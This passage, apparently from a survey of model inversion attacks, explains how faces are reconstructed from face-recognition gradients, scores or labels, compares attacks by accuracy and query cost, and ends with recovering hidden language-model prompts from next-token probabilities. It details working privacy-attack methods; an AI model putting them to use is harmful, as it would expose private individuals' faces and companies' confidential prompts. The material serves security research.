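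Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) offer a more recent explanation in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*. They measured how much of a network's gradient points towards other realistic images. They used a generator to define which changes keep a face realistic, then took the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the closest such change. A cosine of 1 would mean that the whole gradient points towards a realistic change.

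A random direction scores about √(k/d), where k is the length of the latent code and d is the number of values in the image. For a code of 100 numbers and a colour image 64 pixels on a side, that is √(100/12,288), or 0.09. The gradients of ordinarily trained networks scored only slightly higher, and their scores stayed low throughout the search while the network's confidence rose steadily. So nearly all of the change a pixel search makes to the image raises the confidence without making the image more like a face. This differs from softmax regression, where the gradient is a combination of photographs.

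Depth alone does not make inversion fail. Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019) found in *Robust or Private?* that even plain gradient descent could feasibly invert networks trained to resist adversarial examples. Such training favours features that people can see, which Smith and colleagues also connect with easier reconstruction. Peng and colleagues tested the link directly by training networks so that their gradients pointed more towards realistic images, which made the networks easier to invert.

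An attacker can restrict the search to faces, even without control over how the target was trained. Most later attacks do this with a generator. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space*, used a simpler method that also needed fewer queries. They computed an average face and 1,024 "eigenfaces", the patterns that account for most of the variation between faces, from public photographs. Every candidate is the average face plus a weighted mixture of these patterns, so the attacker has to find 1,024 numbers.

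The attack also estimates all the slopes together instead of measuring them one at a time. At each step, the attacker shifts all 1,024 numbers in a random direction, queries the system, then shifts them the opposite way and queries again. The difference between the two scores shows which way to move along that line, and how far. Each step gives only a crude estimate of the gradient, but it takes two queries in total instead of two per number. The paper's description of the method gives about 40,000 queries per face, though another passage gives 20,000. Even the higher figure is fewer queries than the 2015 attack needed for two numerical gradients.

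Razzhigaev and colleagues attacked ArcFace, a modern deep network, using only the similarity score it returned between a submitted picture and the enrolled person. To test the results, they took pairs of photographs, some of the same person and some of different people, and replaced one photograph in each matching pair with a reconstruction. FaceNet, a separate recognition network not used in the attack, then correctly classified 92.2% of the pairs as same or different, compared with 99.2% when all the photographs were real. On a harder set that pairs frontal views with profiles, its accuracy was 83.2%, compared with 95.7%. These figures somewhat overstate the attack's success because the pairs of different people contained no reconstructions.

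Restricting the search to faces did not entirely prevent false matches. ArcFace's similarity score was still rising after 45,000 steps, but FaceNet's levelled off after about 20,000 to 25,000 and sometimes then fell. From then on, the search improved the match with ArcFace without making the face more like the person, so Razzhigaev and colleagues stopped at 20,000.

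## A photograph rebuilt from the score vector it produced

The attacks on face models described so far start from a name and recover a likeness of that person. Yang and colleagues instead start from the scores returned for one photograph and try to recover that photograph. They imagine someone who runs a private picture through an online classifier and posts the scores, as people do with services that rate a face for beauty or age. The attacker sees the posted scores and has black-box access to the same classifier, but doesn't have its training data. Of the ten reconstruction attacks that *SoK* compares, this is the only one that needs no more than black-box access to a model with a fixed training set.

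The attacker trains an inverse model to turn scores into pictures instead of searching for a matching image. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, had used such networks to study how much information about a picture an image classifier retains. Once trained, their network rebuilt an image in about 5 milliseconds, compared with 6 seconds for the gradient search of Mahendran and Vedaldi.

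### Training the inverse model

The attack has four steps:

1. Collect auxiliary images that resemble the hidden photograph, such as public pictures of faces.
2. Send each one to the classifier and store the scores it returns.
3. Train the inverse model to turn each set of scores back into the image that produced it.
4. Give the trained model the victim's scores.

If f is the classifier, g the inverse model and a an auxiliary image, training minimises the average over all auxiliary images of

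‖g(f(a)) − a‖²

This loss is the squared difference in brightness, summed over the pixels. Unlike the search objective, it compares images rather than scores, which is possible because the attacker chose the auxiliary images. It has no penalty R because the inverse model learns what a plausible face looks like from the auxiliary set.

Training with squared error blurs details that the scores don't determine. Suppose two auxiliary faces produce the same scores, and one pixel has a brightness of 0.2 in the first and 0.8 in the second. Predicting 0.2 gives an average squared error of 0.18, while predicting 0.5 gives 0.09, so the network learns to predict 0.5. Dosovitskiy and Brox show that the best possible prediction under this loss is the average of all images that could have produced the scores, weighted by how likely each one is.

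### Truncated scores and logits

People who post their results often post only the top few scores. Yang and colleagues model this by keeping the m largest scores and setting the rest to zero. With m = 2, the vector (0.6, 0.05, 0.06, 0.2, 0.09) becomes (0.6, 0, 0, 0.2, 0). An inverse model trained on full vectors has never seen one that is mostly zeros, and it returns meaningless pictures when m is small. The remedy is to truncate the auxiliary scores in the same way during training, which changes the loss to

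‖g(truncₘ(f(a))) − a‖²

They also turn probabilities back into logits before the inverse model reads them:

z = log f(x) + c

The constant c is one number, learned during training. As in the toy model, unrounded probabilities still contain every difference between logits, but Yang and colleagues argue that softmax weakens the signals of the last layer. The logarithm makes small scores easier to use. If one person's score is 0.0001 for one photograph and 0.000001 for another, the two inputs differ by less than 0.0001, which a network can easily ignore. Their logarithms are −9.2 and −13.8. (A truncated score has no logarithm, so an implementation has to put a fixed value in its place.)

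### Which auxiliary pictures work

Yang and colleagues tested the attack on a classifier of 530 people from FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs. They managed to download 48,579 of its pictures, cropped them to the face and reduced them to 64 by 64 grey pixels. The classifier named 85.7% of new photographs correctly. They trained inverse models on three kinds of auxiliary data:

- other FaceScrub photographs of the same people
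- 195,727 pictures of 9,881 other celebrities from a collection called CelebA, after removing everyone who also appears in FaceScrub
- CIFAR10, a set of 60,000 small pictures of animals and vehicles

With all 530 scores, the first set gave the best reconstructions. CelebA still gave accurate ones, although the inverse model had not been trained on images of any of the people it was reconstructing. CIFAR10 gave poor ones. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the classifier was trained on 50% of FaceScrub in the first test and 80% in the other two.

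A test on handwritten digits is stronger evidence that the scores themselves encode the image. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on five digits and the inverse model on the other five. The inverse model still reconstructed the classifier's five digits fairly accurately, which it could not have done by repeating shapes from its training set.

More surprisingly, the classifier's private training photographs were a poor substitute for public data. An inverse model trained on them alone had an average loss of 0.1072 on new photographs, and adding CelebA cut this to 0.0083. The classifier probably gives overconfident scores to photographs it was trained on, so those scores differ from the ones it gives new photographs. A dishonest developer could get a similar loss, 0.0085, by training the classifier and the inverse model together. That lowered the classifier's accuracy from 78.3% to 76.8%,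 a drop that customers might not notice.

### From 530 scores to 10

Yang and colleagues then trained inverse models on CelebA for m = 530, 100, 50 and 10. They reported that the faces remained recognisable throughout, but with fewer scores the faces looked more like a generic portrait of the person and less like the particular photograph. In one of the hidden pictures, the face was turned to the side. The reconstruction from 100 scores was also turned to the side, but those from 50 and 10 faced the camera.

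Training the classifier on fewer people had a similar effect. The full score vector from a classifier trained on 10 people produced a generic face, much as the top 10 scores out of 530 did.

Yang and colleagues judged these pictures by eye and published only a handful for each m, so the change in pose illustrates the effect without establishing a threshold. It fits what Dosovitskiy and Brox found with AlexNet, a 2012 classifier with 1,000 classes. They recoloured a photograph of a red apple green and blue, and their inverse model recovered the colour from the final scores. Removing the five largest scores did little harm to the reconstructions, because most of the information about the image was in the near-zero scores of the other classes.

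Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured the same effect in current models that answer questions about images. They asked whether an object was in a picture and told the model to reply in one word. They then trained linear classifiers to infer other facts about the picture from the logits of that word. The table gives results for one of the three models, Qwen3-VL-8B. The first results column gives the accuracy of detecting whether a photograph contained a person when the question was about something else. The second gives the average error in counting the other objects in a computer-drawn scene.

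| Available to the attacker | Person present | Error in object count |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 50% | 2.00 |
| 2 logits ("yes" and "no") | 50% | 1.78 |
| Top 20 logits | 58% | 1.55 |
| Several hundred logits | 92% | 0.84 |
| The model's internal state | 94% | 0.60 |

Many commercial APIs return 20 logits. For the 20-logit row, Fedzechkina and colleagues replaced each hidden logit with the smallest visible one. Cutting several hundred logits to 20 removed most, but not all, of what an attacker could learn about the person. These tests recovered single facts, not pictures, so they show which details remain in the logits but not how well an inverse model could reproduce them in an image.

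### Recovered and invented detail

A FaceScrub photograph has 64 × 64 = 4,096 pixels, and the classifier returns 530 scores. The scores add up to 1, so only 529 can vary freely. Around any photograph, there are therefore at least 3,567 independent ways to change the pixels slightly with almost no effect on the scores. The reconstruction has to rely on the prior to choose among these variations. It relies on the prior more if the classifier returns only 10 scores, and a label alone carries at most about 9 bits of information.

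At 8 bits per pixel, the image takes 32,768 bits, while 530 scores stored as 32-bit numbers take 16,960, so some possible images must share a score vector. But there are still far more possible vectors than photographs in the world, so the count doesn't prove that different photographs share one. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) makes the general point that a network that returns exact real numbers for inputs from a finite set can give each input its own output, so in principle no information is lost.

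Noise, rounding and the quality of the inverse model affect how much an attacker can recover in practice. The same paper added noise to the outputs of small networks that encoded patches of nine black or white pixels, where the remaining uncertainty could be computed exactly. The rank correlation between reconstruction quality and the information that survived was 0.97 for the best possible decoder and 0.85 for a linear one. A poor reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that the scores are safe, because the decoder may be weak.

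A good reconstruction can also mislead, because some of its correct details may not have come from the scores. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained some of their networks on image descriptions computed from grey pictures. The networks still often coloured sky, sea and grass correctly, because they had learned what colour such things usually are, but they sometimes got the colour wrong.

One way to separate the effect of the scores from that of the auxiliary set is to change one and keep the other fixed. If the inverse model produces the same feature whatever scores it receives, the feature comes from the auxiliary set. If the feature changes when the attacker retrains on different pictures but keeps the same scores, the scores did not determine it. The best evidence of recovery is a correct detail that the prior makes unlikely. Yang and colleagues recommend auxiliary sets of mostly frontal faces,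 so the pose of a reconstruction that faces the camera may come from the prior. The side view at m = 100 is harder to attribute to the prior.

Blur also helps, but only for inverse models trained on squared error alone. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) attributes the over-smoothed look of earlier reconstructions to averaging over the possible images. Later methods that reward realistic images fill in sharp guesses where the older ones left blurry areas.

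In *Surjective Pseudo-Invertible Neural Networks*, Ehrlich, Arad and colleagues (2026) took the 40 logits that a classifier returned for a face, one for each attribute such as glasses or a hat. They then steered a diffusion model, which builds an image by gradually removing noise, towards a face with the same logits. The result is sharp, but it is one of many faces that fit those logits and need not be the person in the original photograph.

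On 6,000 photographs, the method's own classifier found the intended attributes 92.5% of the time, and an independent classifier found them 87.9% of the time. For a competing method that follows the classifier's gradient, the figures were 92.2% and 73.0%. Much of that method's apparent success came from images in which only the classifier under attack found the intended attributes. Even the 87.9% figure should be interpreted carefully, because hats and neckties are uncommon and guessing that they are absent would often be right. The check also covers only the 40 attributes the attacker already had, so it can't show whether the rest of the face is correct.

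### Full vectors, top scores and labels

*Label-only Model Inversion Attack* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) compared four inverse models that received different amounts of output. The first received the full score vector, the second only the top score, the third a one-hot vector built from the label, and the fourth a score that the attacker had estimated from labels.

To estimate that score, the attacker collects pictures of the person named by the label, adds random noise to them and counts how often the classifier changes its answer. Few changes mean that the pictures lie far from the boundary between classes. If noise with a standard deviation of σ causes a share μ of errors, the distance is about

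d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. With σ = 1 and 16% errors, d is about 1. The attacker also trains a simple linear classifier to tell this person from others, and its weights w convert the distance into a score, 1 / (1 + exp(−d‖w‖)). If ‖w‖ is 1.5, the score is 0.82. The attacker divides the remaining 0.18 equally among the other classes.

The table shows the mean squared error on FaceScrub with 526 people. The two repeats come from the paper's appendix, where the same setting appears as the last step in tests of other factors.

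| Input to the inverse model | Main test | First repeat | Second repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full vector | 0.179 | 0.171 | 0.171 |
| Top score | 0.219 | 0.214 | 0.217 |
| Score estimated from labels | 0.221 | 0.209 | 0.221 |
| One-hot label | 0.297 | 0.233 | 0.270 |

The full score vector gives the lowest error and the one-hot label the highest in every run. The size of the gap is less certain, because the one-hot error varies by 0.064 between runs.

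The two label-based attacks can only produce a picture of the class. Ye and colleagues scored them against a random batch of the person's photographs, whereas the full-vector attack had to match one particular photograph. The results therefore don't show that a label reveals as much about a photograph as the top score does.

More scores helped only up to a point. The full-vector error fell from 0.209 with 10 people in the classifier to 0.171 with 100, and stayed at 0.171 with 526. The error of the label-based estimate fell only slightly, from 0.218 to 0.209.

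The attacker in these tests already had about 20 photographs of each target, all taken from the side or at another awkward angle. *SoK* calls this access to the "same" distribution. With access to only a "similar" distribution, the attacker knows just that the data contains faces. When Ye and colleagues switched to CelebA, which contains none of the targets, the full vector still gave reasonable reconstructions. The other three inputs gave average faces that looked alike regardless of the target.

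This conflicts with Yang and colleagues, who also used CelebA to attack FaceScrub and report highly recognisable faces from one-hot labels. Their inverse model had never seen the targets. For each name, it could learn only an average of the strangers to whom the classifier gave that name, about 370 pictures per name if they were evenly spread. That average will resemble the target if the classifier picks strangers who look like the target. Ye and colleagues blame their failure on the classifier's outputs for strangers, which they call meaningless, but that can't be the whole explanation because the full-vector attack learned from the same strangers and worked. Neither team had people or a separate recognition model check the identities, so it is unclear how much a label alone reveals to an attacker who has no pictures of the target.

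### Generated auxiliary pictures

Attackers may no longer need to collect auxiliary pictures. In *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) made them with Stable Diffusion XL, a public image generator. They prompted it for realistic pictures of each class and discarded any that the target classifier put in a different class. They then added noisy copies, increasing the noise until the classifier's prediction changed, and removed outliers. The attacker still needs to know what each class represents and to see the classifier's scores.

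They compared this with two other inverse models, one trained on the classifier's own training data and one on images of random noise. The figures are mean squared errors.

| Target classifier | Its own training data | Generated, with noisy copies | Generated only | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.042 | 0.061 | 0.28 | 1.201 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR10) | 0.283 | 0.316 | 0.52 | 0.572 |
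| Skin cancer | 0.168 | 0.174 | 0.54 | 0.220 |

Generated pictures did nearly as well as the private data when used with noisy copies. Without the copies, they were only slightly better than random noise on CIFAR10 and much worse on skin cancer. Besides realistic pictures, the inverse model therefore needed examples for which the classifier was less certain, as it often is with real photographs. Increasing the number of pictures from 200 to 500 per class also cut the skin cancer error from 0.51 to 0.17.

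Because the generator may have seen these public datasets during its training, Ye and colleagues built a new set from videos of cats, dogs and birds. The error was 0.054, and the target classifier recognised the right animal in 69% of the reconstructions. The pictures were new to the generator, although it had certainly seen other images of cats, dogs and birds.

They did not test faces. An image generator can draw a cat on request but not a private individual it has never seen, so discarding pictures from the wrong class would leave few or none. An attacker with the full score vector could skip that step and use generated faces of people who don't exist, because the CelebA results show that the auxiliary faces don't have to include the target.

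## The same face models attacked with gradients, scores or labels alone

Most attacks on face models since 2019 search a generator's possible outputs for a face that the model identifies as the target person. Versions exist for every level of access, and researchers have run several against the same models, so we can compare how much gradients, scores and labels help an attacker.

The generator usually comes from a generative adversarial network, or GAN. A second network learns to tell the generator's pictures from real photographs, and the generator adjusts until the second network can't tell them apart. The attacker trains the GAN on public photographs of strangers.

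The attacker then searches for perhaps 100 numbers instead of thousands of pixel values, and is much less likely to end up with the meaningless patterns that made the 2015 attack fail on deep networks. However, the attack can only find faces that the generator can make.

### With gradients

Zhang and colleagues introduced this approach in an attack called GMI. The attacker starts from a random code, generates a face from it and runs the target model on that face. The attacker then computes the gradient back through both networks to find how to change the code to raise the target person's score.

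KED-MI, a white-box attack from 2021, changes both the GAN's training and the search that follows. During training, the attacker also teaches the GAN's second network to predict the target model's outputs, so the generator learns which features affect those outputs. The attacker then searches for a region of codes that score highly instead of a single code.

Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, ran the GMI and KED-MI attacks on a model that recognises 1,000 people from CelebA. Both attacks had full access to the model, but GMI's attack accuracy was 32% and KED-MI's was 82%. The researchers think GMI tends to get stuck on sharp peaks, where one face scores highly but very similar faces do not.

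### With scores

Without gradients, the attacker has to learn from the scores which codes to try next. Han, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Black-Box Model Inversion Attacks*, trained a network to propose codes and rewarded it according to the scores of the resulting faces. They call the attack RLB-MI. In their main tests, the reward for a face comes to

4 log pₜ + 8 log max(10⁻⁷, pₜ − pₒ)

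where pₜ is the target person's score and pₒ is the highest score of anyone else. The second term is constant until the target comes first, because the small number 10⁻⁷ replaces any negative difference.

Scores let the attacker compare two faces even when the model labels both as somebody else. If one face gives the target a score of 0.0001 and another gives 0.001, the second face's reward is about 9 points higher, so the attacker knows it is closer. Once the target has the highest score, the other scores help too. If the target's score stays at 0.30 while the runner-up's drops from 0.25 to 0.10, the reward rises from −28.8 to −17.7.

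Han and colleagues ran 40,000 rounds of one proposal each, then kept the face with the highest score.

### With labels

Kahla and colleagues' own attack, BREP-MI, uses only the name the model returns. It relies on the idea that a face near the middle of a class represents the person better than one near the edge, where a small change to the face would make the model return a different name.

The attacker first generates random faces until the model labels one as the target. They then choose 32 random points on a sphere around that face's code and get the model's label for the face at each point. If some faces get a different label, the attacker averages the directions of those points and moves the code the opposite way. If all 32 are labeled as the target, the attacker saves the code and makes the sphere 30% larger. The search ends when the attacker has spent 1,000 rounds at the same radius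 without success.

The toy model from the first section can illustrate one move if we treat its two inputs as the code. Class 1 covers every point where x₁ is greater than both 0 and x₂. From (1, −0.5), the attacker tests four points at a distance of 2. The points to the right and below are in class 1, the one to the left is in class 3, and the one above is in class 2. Using only these labels, the attacker moves right and down, away from both boundaries.

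Moving towards the middle made the attack much more accurate. When a search reached only the smallest radius, 2, the evaluating classifier matched 23% of the faces to the right person. At a radius of 12.55, which 71% of the searches reached, it matched 80%. Accuracy fell again at larger radii. Kahla and colleagues expected this. They had proved that larger spheres give a better gradient estimate when the class boundary is flat, but that the estimate eventually gets worse when the boundary curves.

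### Labels ahead of scores

Han and colleagues compared attacks at all three levels of access, and the table gives their accuracies. The first three columns cover networks of different designs trained on CelebA. The last two cover Face.evoLVe networks, one trained on 200 people from FaceScrub and the other on 50 from PubFig83, another celebrity collection. The public photographs came from the same collections but showed other people.

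| Attack | Access | VGG16 | ResNet-152 | Face.evoLVe | FaceScrub | PubFig83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | Gradients | 18.5% | 30.0% | 25.4% | 18.0% | 10.0% |
| KED-MI | Gradients | 70.3% | 76.5% | 74.1% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| LB-MI | Scores | 7.5% | 4.1% | 11.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| MIRROR | Scores | 41.3% | 57.0% | 53.0% | 32.5% | 28.0% |
| RLB-MI | Scores | 65.9% | 80.4% | 79.3% | 47.5% | 42.0% |
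| BREP-MI | Labels | 58.1% | 72.9% | 72.1% | 32.5% | 40.0% |

Two of the three score attacks did worse than the label attack, BREP-MI, apart from one tie on FaceScrub. Scores are still at least as useful as labels, because an attacker who receives them can ignore everything except the top class and run BREP-MI. The same argument applies to gradients, even though RLB-MI, a score attack, beat KED-MI, a gradient attack, in four of the five columns.

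LB-MI is the inverse model of Yang and colleagues, and this is not the task it does best. The attacker here has no scores from a victim's photograph, so Kahla and colleagues gave LB-MI a one-hot vector for each person in their own tests. LB-MI also has no GAN and doesn't query the target model to improve its candidates.

MIRROR is a fairer test because it searches the same generator as BREP-MI. Its genetic algorithm keeps the codes with the best scores, then mixes and alters them to produce new ones. MIRROR was designed around StyleGAN, a generator of high-resolution faces, so the smaller generator in this comparison may have worsened its results.

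The clearest evidence that the search method matters comes from a further test of RLB-MI on the Face.evoLVe network for CelebA. Han and colleagues replaced the learning algorithm with two alternatives but kept the same scores and generator. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 67.7% with one and 38.0% with the other, both below the 72.1% that BREP-MI achieved with labels alone.

RLB-MI's lead over BREP-MI also varies. It is 15 percentage points on FaceScrub but 2 points on PubFig83, or one person out of 50.

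### The number of queries

The attacks also differ in how many queries they need, and published counts are not always comparable. Kahla and colleagues put BREP-MI at 10,000 to 16,000 queries per person. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2023) reports 17.98 million for one CelebA model, or about 60,000 for each of the 300 people in that set-up. The stopping rule probably explains most of the difference, because 1,000 unsuccessful rounds of 32 points take 32,000 queries.

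*From Head to Tail* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists 80,000 queries per person for RLB-MI, which is consistent with two queries in each of its 40,000 rounds. In the main tests both queries would be for the same face, so a program that avoided the repeat could halve the number. MIRROR needs 100,000 queries once, plus 20,000 for each person.

The table combines these counts with those for two newer attacks, SMILE and LOKT. The last column scales the costs up to 300 people.

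| Attack | Access | One person | 300 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRROR | Scores | 120,000 | 6.1 million |
| RLB-MI | Scores | 80,000 | 24 million |
| SMILE | Scores | 3,500 | 302,500 |
| BREP-MI | Labels | about 60,000 | about 18 million |
| LOKT | Labels | 12.66 million | 12.66 million |

Li and colleagues give $0.001 as a low price for one call to a commercial face recognition API. At that price, reconstructing one face costs about $80 with RLB-MI and $3.50 with SMILE. LOKT costs $12,660 however many people the attacker targets, so it is cheaper than BREP-MI only for more than about 210 people. A provider could also notice thousands of queries for similar faces and block the account.

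### Scores with few queries

Li and colleagues tested their own attack, SMILE, on ready-made models that recognise thousands of people. When they sent 2,500 generated faces to a model that recognises 8,631 people, 88% of those people were never the model's top match for any face. After 20,000 faces, the share was still 66%. BREP-MI uses only labels and can't begin until the model has assigned a face to the target, so it would have had no starting point for most of these people. Each score vector, by contrast, contains a number for all 8,631.

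SMILE uses those numbers to build a surrogate, a local model that imitates the target. The attacker downloads a face recognition network trained on other people and retrains its last two layers to reproduce the scores for the 2,500 faces. They then run a gradient attack on the surrogate and use the result to start a search that takes another 1,000 queries to the real model.

A surrogate can be useful even if it copies the target poorly. For one target, the surrogate identified only 9% of real photographs of the private people, but SMILE still reached an attack accuracy of 44%, compared with 43% for RLB-MI and 24% for MIRROR. Li and colleagues attacked only 49 people, so the one-point gap between SMILE and RLB-MI is negligible, but SMILE used about a twentieth as many queries. On a model that recognises 10,575 people, SMILE reached 39% to 52%, depending on the surrogate, compared with 16%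 for MIRROR and 0% for RLB-MI.

Some of the faces counted as successes for RLB-MI may not look like their targets. Li and colleagues found that their evaluation classifier accepted some of the method's badly distorted faces with high confidence.

They also tried building the surrogate from labels, and attacked only the people who had come first most often. Accuracy on the model of 8,631 people was 16% or 22% with 2,500 queries, depending on the surrogate, and 24% with 20,000. The comparison with SMILE's 44% isn't exact, because this version left out the final search. But it had the advantage of attacking the easiest targets, while SMILE was tested on the first 49 people in the dataset.

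Exposure to the label attack depends partly on the person. For each of two generators, Li and colleagues listed the 300 people who came first most often among 2,500 faces. The lists shared 47 names, while two random lists would share about 10.

On some models, attacks that used gradients still did far better than attacks that used scores. PPA, a white-box attack that works with ready-made generators, identified all 49 people on the model where SMILE reached 44%. On the same model, the gradient version of MIRROR reached 63%, compared with 24% for the genetic algorithm. On the model of 10,575 people, however, PPA's 57% was only slightly above SMILE's best result.

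### Labels with many queries

LOKT, the attack by Nguyen and colleagues, builds its surrogate from labels alone. When they simply had the target model label public photographs and trained a surrogate on those labels, running KED-MI on it gave an attack accuracy of only 6%. Some people in the private data resemble few of the people in the public photographs, so the surrogate has little data from which to learn about them.

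LOKT therefore generates its own training pictures. Its generator takes a latent code and the name of the person to draw. The target model labels each picture with a name, and the surrogate trains on these labels, even when they differ from the requested names. The surrogate then guides the generator towards faces that match the requested names. As training goes on, people who resemble few strangers appear more often in the generated pictures. With this surrogate, KED-MI's accuracy rose to 42%.

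A surrogate trained only on labels has no access to the target model's confidence scores, but the two models still tend to give high scores to the same faces. Nguyen and colleagues connect this with how neural networks learn. Networks learn simple, general patterns first, so the surrogate gives typical faces of a person high scores early in training, and the target model usually gives those faces high scores too.

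With a stronger gradient attack and three surrogates, LOKT reached 93.9% on a CelebA model where BREP-MI reached 73.9%. People shown five real photographs of someone and one reconstruction from each attack preferred LOKT's 64% of the time.

BREP-MI reached 72.1% in Han and colleagues' test on a similar model, so the two studies are roughly comparable. By that comparison, LOKT also beat RLB-MI, which reached 79.3% with scores. But LOKT used a better gradient attack and made millions of queries, and an attacker with scores could train the same kind of surrogate at least as well.

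Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unstoppable Attack*, replaced the GAN with a diffusion model. They used the target model to label a set of public photographs, then trained the diffusion model to generate a face for a given label. The attacker generates several faces, alters each one at random and keeps those that the target model still labels correctly. The diffusion model's only training examples for a label are photographs of strangers who were given that label, so it learns what those strangers have in common.

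### Whether the gap has narrowed

In the most recent comparison, Liu and Zhu attacked networks of the same design trained on faces, palmprints and irises. They counted a reconstruction as a success only if both the target model and a separate evaluator classified it as the right person.

| Data | People | BREP-MI (labels) | RLB-MI (scores) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 530 | 52.1% | 57.9% |
| Irises | 150 | 66.0% | 90.7% |
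| Palmprints | 50 | 20.0% | 54.0% |

BREP-MI could make 100,000 queries per person here, at least five times as many as RLB-MI, but it came close only on faces. Liu and Zhu suggest that palmprints are harder because a person's identity depends on fine local lines, which the generator may not have learned to reproduce. The newer label attacks did not close the gap. The diffusion attack had little success on palmprints. On an iris model stored at 4-bit precision, LOKT succeeded for 8.7% of people and BREP-MI for 66%. LOKT may have done poorly partly because it was trained for 20,000 rounds instead of the 100,000 that Nguyen and colleagues used.

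For faces, the gap has narrowed when the classifier covers at most about a thousand people and the attacker can make many queries. Hiding the scores gives those people little protection. Hiding them helps more when the classifier covers thousands of people or the provider limits queries, because each label gives information about only one person. Meanwhile, SMILE has made scores more useful to an attacker who can make relatively few queries.

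### What the generator adds

As with the inverse models, some of the detail in a recovered face comes from the public data. Every generated photograph has to include some lighting, background and hairstyle, even though the target model's scores may hardly depend on them.

The attack's accuracy can depend heavily on the generator's training data. Kahla and colleagues kept the same target models but trained a new generator on FFHQ, a large and varied set of faces. BREP-MI's accuracy fell from 76% to 46% on CelebA. It rose from 66% to 80% on PubFig83, where the first generator had learned from only 33 people. Han and colleagues made the same change, but their accuracy on PubFig83 fell from 40% to 36%, so the same change can help or hurt. In both studies, changing the generator didn't affect the target model's output for a given picture.

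RLB-MI has a setting that controls how much of a random starting code remains in each result. At zero, the attack concentrates on one face with the highest possible score, which can make the result look more certain than it is. At higher values, the attack returns a range of faces. If two of them score equally well but have different hair, the scores did not determine the hair. But a detail that appears in every result may still be the generator's default rather than something the scores determined.

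The target model contributes least when the attacker uses a label only as a filter. In their work on generated auxiliary pictures, Ye and colleagues propose that a label-only attacker pick a random picture from the right class. The right label may be enough for a class such as "dog", but it is weak evidence that a picture resembles a particular person. In BREP-MI's results at the smallest radius, the target model had given the right name to all 32 test faces around each result, yet the evaluating classifier accepted only 23% of the results.

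Researchers usually exclude the targets from the generator's training data, but a real attacker may not be able to. Liu and colleagues point out that a large public collection could include some of the targets, and the attacker wouldn't know which ones. The generator might then reproduce a target's face from public photographs, and the attack would only link that face to one of the model's labels.

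## Hidden prompts recovered from next-token probabilities

A face classifier returns one score for each person it was trained to recognize. Similarly, a language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary, a word or part of a word, comes next. The hidden input is the prompt, the text given to the model. Companies often put their own instructions, called a system message, before the user's text, and prompts can also contain private documents. An attacker who sees the probabilities but not the prompt can try to reconstruct the prompt from them.

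In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) were the first to recover hidden prompts from next-token probabilities. They attacked the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a model from Meta that anyone can download. It comes in a base version, which continues whatever text it receives, and a Chat version, which Meta trained further to follow instructions. Later studies also used these 2023 models, so results are easy to compare across studies.

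### Traces of the prompt in unlikely tokens

Before predicting a token, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state, then computes every token's logit from that list. Training rewards good predictions of the next token, but nothing forces the hidden state to drop other information. Fedzechkina and colleagues point out that the model's layers also have connections that carry earlier information forward, which tends to preserve details the next token doesn't need.

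In one example from Morris and colleagues, the prompt is a question about who painted the Mona Lisa. The tokens whose probability rose most above their usual level included "Leon", "Vincent", "Madonna" and "Renaissance". Few of these would be sensible next words, but together they reveal the prompt's subject.

To see how long such traces last, Morris and colleagues took 100 passages from Wikipedia and had GPT-4 replace one word near the start of each with a close synonym. They ran the base Llama 2 model on both versions of each passage and compared its next-token probabilities at increasing distances from the swap. The KL divergence, which weights the change in each token's log probability by how likely the token is, fell towards zero farther from the swap. But many bits still differed when they measured the Hamming distance, which is the number of differing bits when both sets of probabilities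 are stored at 16 bits per number.

The two measures disagree because most tokens are very unlikely. If one token's probability doubles from one in a million to two in a million, its log probability rises by 0.69, which is easy to detect, but the KL divergence changes by less than a millionth.

The swap proves that an early word still affects the output many tokens later, but not that anyone could identify the word, because the bit count doesn't distinguish meaningful changes from rounding differences. To show that the word could be identified, Morris and colleagues had to build something that could recover the prompt from the probabilities.

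### An inverse model for prompts

They collected 2.33 million prompts, ran them through Llama 2 and recorded the probabilities for the first token of each response. They then trained an inverse model to turn the probabilities back into the prompt, much as Yang and colleagues had turned face scores back into photographs. They started from T5, a Google language model with 222 million parameters that reads one text and writes another.

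T5's input is a sequence of words, each represented by 768 numbers, whereas Llama 2 outputs 32,000 probabilities. Morris and colleagues took the logarithms, cut the list into 42 pieces of 768 (padding the last with zeros) and passed each piece through its own small network. T5 then processed the results as if they were a sentence of 42 words.

Studies of prompt recovery usually report three measures:

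- Exact match is the share of prompts that the attacker reproduces in full, with every token correct.
- BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many of the reconstruction's words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, also occur in the original. It runs from 0 to 100 and penalises reconstructions that are too short.
- Token F1 ignores word order. If P is the share of reconstructed tokens that occur in the prompt and R is the share of the prompt's tokens that occur in the reconstruction, F1 is 2PR / (P + R), usually given as a percentage.

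Suppose the prompt is "Book a table for Anna tonight" and the attacker recovers "Book a table for Maria tonight". If each word is one token, the token F1 is 83 and BLEU is 54, but the exact match is zero. Token F1 and BLEU give partial credit for recovering the request, even though the name is wrong.

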